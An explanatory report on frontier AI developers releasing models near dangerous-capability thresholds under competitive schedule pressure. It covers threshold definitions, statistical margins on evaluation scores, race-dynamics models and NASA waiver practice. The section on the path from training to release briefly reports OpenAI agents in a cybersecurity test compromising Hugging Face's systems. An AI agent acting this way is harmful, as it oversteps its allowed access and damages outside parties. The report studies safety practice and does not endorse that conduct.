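# Releasing AI models close to known safety thresholds under schedule pressure

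## What is a safety threshold for an AI model, and what does it mean to be close to one?

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or frontier models, test each new model for a few abilities that could cause great damage, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. For each of these abilities, the larger developers set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level at which their own rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a capable model can do: training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run).

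Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the principle in February 2026 as one of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, stricter safeguards apply. Setting the limit before measuring is ordinary practice in other fields. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that an organisation following the standard risk management process sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning and compares the risk with them later. They also found that emerging practices for frontier AI often fit badly with the established frameworks.

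### From training to release

A developer first trains a frontier model to predict very large amounts of text, then applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the model's life into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, without live internet access. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work. External deployment makes it available to people and organisations more broadly. OpenAI says a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment.

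A threshold that applies only at release would miss risks that arise earlier. The middle stage is easy to overlook because nobody outside the company sees it. Employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported from the same OpenAI post. Harm can occur even earlier, without any release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names that incident as one reason for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

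### Two sets of thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

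In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- working "without human intervention", it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems";
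- starting from no more than "a high level desired goal", it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

(A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in.)

In December 2025 OpenAI explained that High covers, among other things, models that can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems. That already sounds much like Critical, which differs mostly in the breadth of "all severity levels" and "many", and in the model acting without a human. The threshold wording contains no numbers, so somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many".

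OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies for the real threshold. It chooses "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the real one. It can also add "deep dives", such as expert attacks or laboratory studies. An internal advisory group then weighs all the evidence together. The distance between a score and an indicative threshold can therefore be measured, but how close the model is to the real threshold remains a matter of judgement.

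Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, separate known weapons from novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a web page that restates the definitions, puts a model at CB-1 if it could significantly help people with only basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) to obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. OpenAI's biological thresholds are similar, with novices and known threats at High and new threats at Critical.

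CB-2 has also moved. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, to "better track the threat model of concern". The earlier text, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, dealt with help to moderately resourced teams that had expert backing. Under the newer text the model would have to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists across the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. Perhaps it was, but a change of wording can alter every model's distance from a threshold overnight without any change in the models, so a claim that some model lies below CB-2 needs a version number. (Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.)

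### Three margins

A safety margin is the distance between a system's estimated state and the limit at which people judge it unsafe, minus an allowance for uncertainty. A developer whose model is near a capability threshold has three safety margins to monitor.

The ability margin is how far the model's dangerous ability lies below the threshold, and it can disappear quickly. A common test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, scores on this test rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might reach High.

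The safeguard margin is how far the protection exceeds what the model's ability requires. Assessing it involves estimating residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each one to safeguards, and sets for each safeguard a method of measurement and a level of efficacy it must reach. Outsiders see only part of this process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a model OpenAI was then preparing for release, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not state there what rate it needed, so readers can't work out the margin from these figures. Refusals are also only one layer of protection, with automated classifiers and account monitoring behind them.

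Another margin is time, meaning how long the developer has left to test both the ability and the safeguards before a launch or the next stage of training. OpenAI tries to protect this margin by starting work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Anthropic's first policy tried to quantify the margin with a "6x scaling buffer", which meant roughly that a model that passed its tests should stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective training computation. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using current techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and thought the risk was minimal at the time.

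### What crossing a threshold does

Developers can usually release a model that has crossed a safety threshold, but they must first meet demanding requirements. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, along with suitable security during development. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

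Under the 2025 wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, provided that it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. The ability margin and the safeguard margin were therefore alternatives, and a developer that had lost one could rely on the other.

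OpenAI's public position once appeared stricter. Before April 2025, it said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported. The revised framework allowed it to consider releasing models it judged high-risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

When a model nears a threshold, people tend to ask first whether it is dangerous enough to need more protection. Once the answer is "yes" or "we can't tell", they ask whether the protection is good enough. With Astra, this shift took less than a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September it declared that Astra met that level and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

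There is a reasonable case for rules that allow a model past a threshold to be released with safeguards. A dangerous ability may also be useful (defenders want to find zero-days too), and a flat ban would give developers a strong motive to avoid finding out that a model had crossed the threshold. The drawback is that safety then depends on the safeguard margin, and the safeguards must hold against people who are trying to get around them.

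### A margin of eight points, or three

Suppose a developer has set its limit at a 20% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, and the model succeeds in 24 of 200 test runs, or 12%. The apparent ability margin is 8 percentage points, but uncertainty in the test result means the true margin could be smaller.

But 24 successes in 200 runs are a sample. A model whose true success rate was 15% would quite often produce a result as low as this by luck. The usual way to express the doubt is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. The simplest version starts from the standard error,

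$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{200}} \approx 0.023,$$

and goes 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 7.5% to 16.5%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that behaves better when the rate is low or the runs are few, gives 8.2% to 17.2%. Either way the top of the range is at about 17%, and the margin that remains after an allowance for chance is about 3 points.

The number of runs matters a great deal. Here is the same 12% success rate from a shorter and a longer test, again with Wilson intervals:

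| Runs | Successes | 95% interval | From the top of the interval to the 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 5.6% to 23.8% | 3.8 points over |
| 200 | 24 | 8.2% to 17.2% | 2.8 points under |
| 800 | 96 | 9.9% to 14.4% | 5.6 points under |

With 50 runs, the testers cannot exclude a true rate above the limit, which is a small-scale example of being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer may then treat the model as though it had crossed, which is called a precautionary designation, or keep testing. With 800 runs the uncertainty is much smaller, but halving the width of the interval around the estimated rate takes about four times as many runs.

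Whether a model is close to a threshold therefore depends on both the model and the test. A model is close when the remaining uncertainty is about as large as its distance from the threshold, or when the progress expected before the next test would cover that distance. By the second criterion, even an 8-point margin may be small. If success rates on the invented tasks rose as fast as those capture-the-flag scores did in 2025, about 16 points a month, the developer's next models would use up the apparent margin in about two weeks.

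All of this accounts only for chance variation in the results. It assumes that the runs are independent, that the tasks are well chosen, and that the testers got the model to show its full ability. Failure to draw out that ability is a separate source of error.

### Schedule pressure

Schedule pressure is any downside of delay that affects the people who decide whether a system is safe enough to proceed. It can come from a missed launch date or from a holdup in internal work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks while it secured its research systems. Meeting the higher standards took substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business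 Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue their work until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI accepted the delay, but it affected colleagues of the people who had to decide when the work could resume.

Schedule pressure does little harm to the decision when the margin is wide. If the model in the example had succeeded in 2 runs out of 200, another week of testing would almost certainly not have changed the verdict. At 24 out of 200, another week might well change it. Extra testing is most useful when its result could stop the launch, but that is also when people who badly want to launch have the least reason to order it.

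Rushed testing can also make a model seem further from a threshold than it is. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, takes time, and a model tends to score low when testers do little of it. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and reported that the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

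Whether a model passes can depend on whether the rule applies to the measured success rate or to the top of the interval around it. If the top of the interval must be below the limit, a hurried test makes release less likely, because fewer runs produce a wider interval. In this case, the 50-run test fails and the 200-run test passes. If the rule uses only the success rate, both tests pass at 12%, and a team that is short of time can stop at 50 runs without reducing its chance of release.

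## Where does the deadline pressure come from, and has it shortened safety testing?

Frontier developers mostly choose their own launch dates, and the pressure to keep a date comes from what they expect to lose by missing it. Anthropic gave an unusually full account of those expected losses in the S-1 it filed on 26 October 2026. An S-1 is the document in which an American company describes its business and risks before it first sells shares to the public.

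### What a late model costs

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Delaying a release by a month postpones that income, and customers who switch to a rival's new model during that month may not return. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long, and the research institute Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Şafak, estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months.

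Leads among the top developers are short too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". (Tech Trenches, a blog very critical of Anthropic, quotes him.) An extra month of testing can use up a good part of a lead that short.

A delay to one model can also delay the next. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in a September draft of its prospectus, called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. If releases overlap, a team that spends longer on one model presumably starts late on the next.

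Anthropic must pay some costs whether or not it releases a model. It has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers since late 2025, by Yeni Şafak's count, and including cancellable and planned contracts nearly doubles that total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi, gives a figure of roughly $800 billion, probably because it includes those contracts. The agreements with one supplier, SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That would equal more than half of Anthropic's recent monthly revenue, which averaged about $5.6 billion in the third quarter. Revenue for that quarter was $16.8 billion, compared with $16.3 billion for the whole first half of the year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1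 Confronts Doomsday* highlights the filing's warning that slower growth than expected could strain the company's cash, because customers mostly pay by usage while many of the bills are fixed.

Anthropic could pay its bills through a month's delay. At the end of June it held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Zvi considers it profitable. It would have more trouble regaining its position if rivals moved ahead during that month.

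Investors add to the pressure, although it is hard to say how much. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and its shares began trading on 19 November. A listed company reports its sales every quarter, so investors can see the missing sales when a launch slips past the end of a quarter. Yet when Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed a training run, its shares rose about 7%. That was only one day's trading, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027.

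Governments also compete with each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead in AI. Unlike commercial pressure, this fear can make rushing seem like the cautious choice. A developer who believes that an authoritarian state would build AI first and misuse it may consider its own delay dangerous.

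### What developers have admitted

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure".

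These people work under this pressure, so their statement carries some weight, but it was not entirely independent of management. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, and a company that wants government action that applies to every company has some interest in saying it cannot act alone.

Anthropic was more specific with its investors, warning in the S-1 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company also acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* added that the possible results include harm to Anthropic's reputation and new regulation. Anthropic told investors that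 it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it might get them wrong. The September draft described safety work as "resource-intensive" and as competing with computing power and staff for limited funds. Earlier that month, Anthropic had estimated that roughly 6% of its research computing went to safety, based on one week in July.

Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the presence of a warning is little guide to how likely the event is. But a false statement in a prospectus also carries legal risk, so the S-1 is good evidence that Anthropic regards the trade-off between safety and speed as real and large enough that investors need to know about it. The filing is not evidence that Anthropic cut any particular test short.

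There is firmer evidence that competition changed a written rule. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches blog post, reports his argument that one company pausing while the others continue does not make the world safer. The post accepts this reasoning and describes it as worrying because it is sound.

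### How long testers get

Complaints about rushed testing go back at least to 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet its May launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days.

TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) relays the second report's claims, which came from eight unnamed people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers. They said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. For o3, the reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, they had under a week. One o3 tester called the change "reckless". The sources compared this with GPT-4, which OpenAI had given them six months to review. Its concerning capabilities had come to light only after two months.

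OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond one company. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. It also reported that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large evaluation. Cost also limits testing. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws, and that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

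Automation can make up for a shorter testing period, but only for some kinds of testing. Suppose each run of a hacking task takes two hours. A developer that can run 40 copies at once completes 480 runs a day and finishes an 800-run test in less than two days. An outside tester whose shared connection allows four at a time completes 48 a day and needs nearly 17 days. Given five days, that tester gets 240 runs, which leaves a wider interval around the measured rate. Parallel computing helps little when an expert has to try something, think about the answer and then try something else. If the account of GPT-4 is right, its testers needed two months for this kind of work.

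All the testing times in these reports come from unnamed sources. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, speaks on the record in Axios, where he treats short testing windows as a fact and attributes them to testers' dependence on the companies' voluntary cooperation: "you have to stay on their good side." That dependence also gives testers a good reason to stay anonymous, so the lack of names is not a strong reason to doubt the reports, but it makes them hard to combine. If OpenAI's testers were already down to days in April 2025, then "days instead of weeks" in July 2026 must mean that testing times had lengthened in between, or that the reports describe different testers, companies or kinds of test. Neither Axios nor TechBriefly cites a model-by-model record of testing times that would show which is true.

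Testing before release is also only part of the total. Developers test during training as well, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should too, because a model can already cause harm at that stage. Some outsiders now get more time. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, although it reported on the pace of AI progress there rather than clearing a model for launch. Some outside testers have probably lost time before launches, but these reports don't show whether testing has shrunk overall, or by how much.

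### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition can reduce safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is $s$, its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1 - s$.

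A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. At $e = 0$ a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, and the enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4, which B can beat by choosing a level just under 0.2. B's AI would then end in disaster about 80% of the time, but B prefers a 20% chance of success to A winning. A can foresee this, so it cuts its own safety level to 0.3. That raises its score to 0.6, which B could not beat even by dropping every precaution. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

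A's safety level has ended up equal to its lead. More generally, call the lead $\Delta$ and A's safety level $s_A$. To overtake A, B must go down to a level of $s_A - \Delta$, which is also what winning is then worth to B. Letting A win is worth $s_A(1 - e)$. B stops competing when these are equal, which happens at

$$s_A = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If A's lead is larger than the enmity, A can work at full safety. With the enmity halved to 0.5, A can work at a safety level of 0.6 with the same lead of 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

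The other extreme is a race in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Suppose one of them shaves off a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the top of the range from which capabilities are drawn at random. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$, a loss of $\varepsilon/n$. Gain and loss balance at

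$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved a middle case, in which each team knows its own capability only. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Capability range $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
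|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make a disaster more likely here, and lower enmity makes it less likely. A larger $\mu$ helps as well, because skill then matters more and cutting precautions gains a team relatively little. (There is an exception for the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is large, extra teams reduce the risk, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is then less likely to win.)

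Surprisingly, teams in this model are never less safe, and are usually much safer, when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

### Where real companies differ

In the model, teams compete once for a single prize. AI companies sell competing products at the same time and release new ones every few months, so a company that finishes second still has customers and can soon try again. That should make desperate gambles less attractive. But companies also race again with every release, and the winner's precautions are not the only ones that matter, because a careless company in third place can also cause harm.

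The model also leaves out reputation and liability. It gives everyone a payoff of 0 in a disaster, which implies, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, that a disaster hits all firms equally. In practice, a company whose AI model helps an attacker can expect lawsuits and lost customers that its rivals may escape, which gives it a private reason to be careful. Anthropic lists legal claims among its own risks. This incentive is weaker when the harm is diffuse or hard to trace, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Anthropic also told investors that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry, so even a careful company could be harmed by its rivals' carelessness.

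The model also leaves out time, because all the teams choose once and then the race is over. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology step by step until each decides to stop for good. While either firm continues, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm benefits from continuing as long as this raises its profits faster than it adds risk. If another month of development would add 3% to profits and bring a 2% chance of disaster, a firm continues. Once another month would add only 1% for the same risk, it prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too.

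If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race cannot go past the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival stood still, because a firm that stops there knows the other will see it and follow. If firms find out slowly, they can keep each other racing until disaster, because a firm that stops alone may fall behind before its rival reacts. Information about whether a rival has stopped therefore helps here, whereas the harm in the 2013 model came from information about how capable a rival is.

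Faster news does not always help, however, because it can tempt a firm that is only moderately sure its rival is rational to wait for the rival to stop first. In both models, the teams also consider only their own payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh's firms stop when the risk to their profits gets too large, which may be much later than the public would choose if it could also be harmed.

This account fits what some executives have said. It quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

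### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete", but concedes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he explains how this is supposed to work. Other companies can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and responsible practices attract staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

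A small change to the 2013 model shows what this would do. (It is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper or in Amodei's essays.) Suppose that safety wins a team enough recruits and customers to make up for a fraction $r$ of the speed it costs. The score becomes $c - (1 - r)s$, and the leader's safety level becomes

$$s_A = \frac{\Delta}{(1 - r)\,e}.$$

With $r = 0.5$, team A's lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the same improvement as halving the enmity. If $r$ reached 1, safety would not put A at any disadvantage in the race, and A could take every precaution. The dispute between the two pictures is therefore largely about the size of $r$, which nobody has measured. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

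Another model, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), partly supports the idea of a race to the top. In the model, a provider supplies AI to several competing firms, and both the provider and the firms invest in safety. Competing over safety leads the firms to invest more in it, but competition also reduces their profits and so their ability to invest. Beyond some point, more competition can do harm. The competing firms are the provider's customers, not rival frontier developers, so the result shows only that a race to the top is possible in principle, not that OpenAI and Anthropic are in one.

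Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, which has more influence over the others, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has said more bluntly that "you can't do safety from second place," a remark Zvi includes in a critic's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In the 2013 model, too, a leader can take more safety precautions the further it is ahead. But every company can use that reasoning to justify hurrying now in order to be careful later, even though only one can be in the lead.

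Recruits and customers can reward only the safety measures they can see, such as a published policy or an outside evaluator working on site. They mostly can't see an extra week of testing before launch unless the developer publishes the dates. The developer, however, can easily see the sales lost to the delay.

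## How do safety engineers set a margin, and when do they accept a smaller one?

Structural engineers set their safety margin at the start of a project, before anyone knows whether it will run late. They multiply the largest load they expect by a number called the factor of safety, then check that a part can carry that larger load. Some projects cannot keep the full margin, and spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power have written procedures for going ahead with a smaller one.

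### The factor and the margin

The US space agency publishes its factors in NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022). Engineers start from the limit load, the largest load they expect a part to meet in its whole service life. A metal part must be able to carry 1.4 times that load without breaking. The margin of safety is whatever strength remains beyond this requirement:

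$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{allowable load}}{\text{factor} \times \text{applied load}} - 1$$

The allowable load is the most the part can carry, and the applied load here is the limit load. Suppose a metal bracket can carry 168 kilonewtons and its designers expect at most 100. Then

$$\frac{168}{1.4 \times 100} - 1 = +0.20.$$

A margin of zero just meets the requirement. At +0.20, the expected load could grow by a fifth, to 120, before the bracket fell short. Now suppose that a better analysis of the launch raises the expected load to 125:

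$$\frac{168}{1.4 \times 125} - 1 = -0.04$$

The bracket no longer meets the requirement, and it may fly only with a waiver, a recorded decision to proceed anyway.

Designers can still expect a bracket with a negative margin to hold. This one can carry 34% more than the newly estimated load, so a manager with a launch date may find the requirement excessive. The required extra 40% allows for uncertainty, like the interval around a measured success rate in the earlier example of an AI test. A load that the designers now know about has used up some of that allowance.

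Each margin also applies to only one location on a part under one load condition, as Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure* explains. A large margin at one end of a wing therefore does not make up for a small one at the other.

### What the factor covers

The factor protects against things the designers could not calculate, such as loads larger than predicted, hidden flaws in the material, and errors in the mathematical model of the structure. ECSS (2019), a European space standard, has a separate "model factor" for how well the mathematical model represents the real structure and a "project factor" for an immature design that may still change.

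NASA requires a larger factor where engineers know less about how a part will fail:

| Part | Minimum factor against breaking |
|---|---|
| Metal | 1.4 |
| Composite, uniform area (separate test article) | 1.4 |
| Composite, at joints and changes of thickness (safety-critical) | 2.0 |
| Glass on robotic spacecraft, tested | 3.0 |
| Straps and fabrics whose failure would cost a life or the vehicle | 4.0 |
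| Unpressurised glass on robotic spacecraft, analysed but not tested | 5.0 |

Published strength figures for glass can be misleading because glass always contains small flaws, which moisture helps grow into cracks. For metal structures, NASA says that using a larger safety factor "does not by itself justify" skipping the test. Engineers also need a good technical reason, such as that the structure is simple and they have high confidence in its loads, or that it closely resembles one that has already passed.

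These factors come from experience, and nobody derived them from a target probability of failure. The same factor can therefore go with very different risks. Take a part whose average strength is 140 and whose average load is 100, a ratio of exactly 1.4. If load and strength vary independently along normal curves, with standard deviations of 10 and 7, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is

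$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{140 - 100}{\sqrt{10^2 + 7^2}}\right) \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 1 in 1,900, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations double, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. (Real parts do much better than this, because engineers use the largest expected load and a cautious figure for strength instead of averages.) A factor of 1.4 is adequate for metal spacecraft parts because engineers already know roughly how much their loads and materials vary.

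For the same reason, NASA sets conditions for using its safety factors. Engineers must define the loads and operating environment well, and the standard assumes they have already measured the materials' properties for that environment. Test hardware should resemble the flight hardware as closely as practical, and the project must document any differences.

### Spending the factor on a known defect

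Suppose inspectors find a crack in the bracket that cuts its strength by a quarter, from 168 to 126, while the expected load remains 100. The bracket can still carry 26% more than that load, but the 26% is no longer available to cover surprises.

Suppose the designers are wrong about two things. The real load is 115, and the metal is 10% weaker than they think. The cracked bracket can carry only 113, so it breaks, while a sound one would have carried 151. The cracked bracket would have survived either mistake alone, so several successful flights might have seemed to confirm that the crack was harmless.

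If engineers put the reduced strength into the formula, the margin is −0.10, and the project needs a waiver. It is dangerous to treat the safety factor as spare strength and not recalculate the margin, as NASA managers did with damaged seals before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

### Waivers and the people who sign them

NASA's rules for structures allow a project to use a lower safety factor if it cannot meet the required one. The organisation developing the part must propose another way to verify its strength and write a risk assessment that justifies using it. A technical authority, someone outside the project's chain of command, must approve the assessment before the project goes ahead. A written waiver records the reasons for what NASA calls a "one-time exception", and later missions may not cite it as a precedent.

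Without the ban on precedents, an approved exception could be used as evidence for the next one, and the real requirement would soon become whatever the last project was allowed to do.

Paperwork alone did not prevent this on the space shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, counted 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about 77%, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. It granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, so having a waiver did not show that the risk was small.

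*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, an article on Space.com, adds that most of the waivers in effect in 2003 dated from a purge after Challenger. It cites an earlier review team's warning that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers. Managers probably could not weigh three thousand exceptions as carefully as they could weigh one.

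The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also objected that the shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers to those requirements. The programme paid for much of the safety staff's work, an arrangement that government auditors had criticised in 1990. One manager at the Johnson Space Center had to give an independent assessment of activities that the same manager ran. The board recommended a separate technical authority with sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

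NASA adopted the idea for all its spaceflight programmes. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* list three authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medical matters. The engineering authority began as a separate network of specialists, but NASA later moved it into its existing engineering organisations, which made it less separate than the board had asked for.

Anyone who waives a requirement must also tell the next level of management. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explain that someone there may have relied on that requirement in a wider risk analysis. If the team responsible for the cracked bracket lowered its safety factor without telling anyone, an engineer calculating the risk to the whole vehicle would still assume the bracket was sound.

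### Flying with broken equipment

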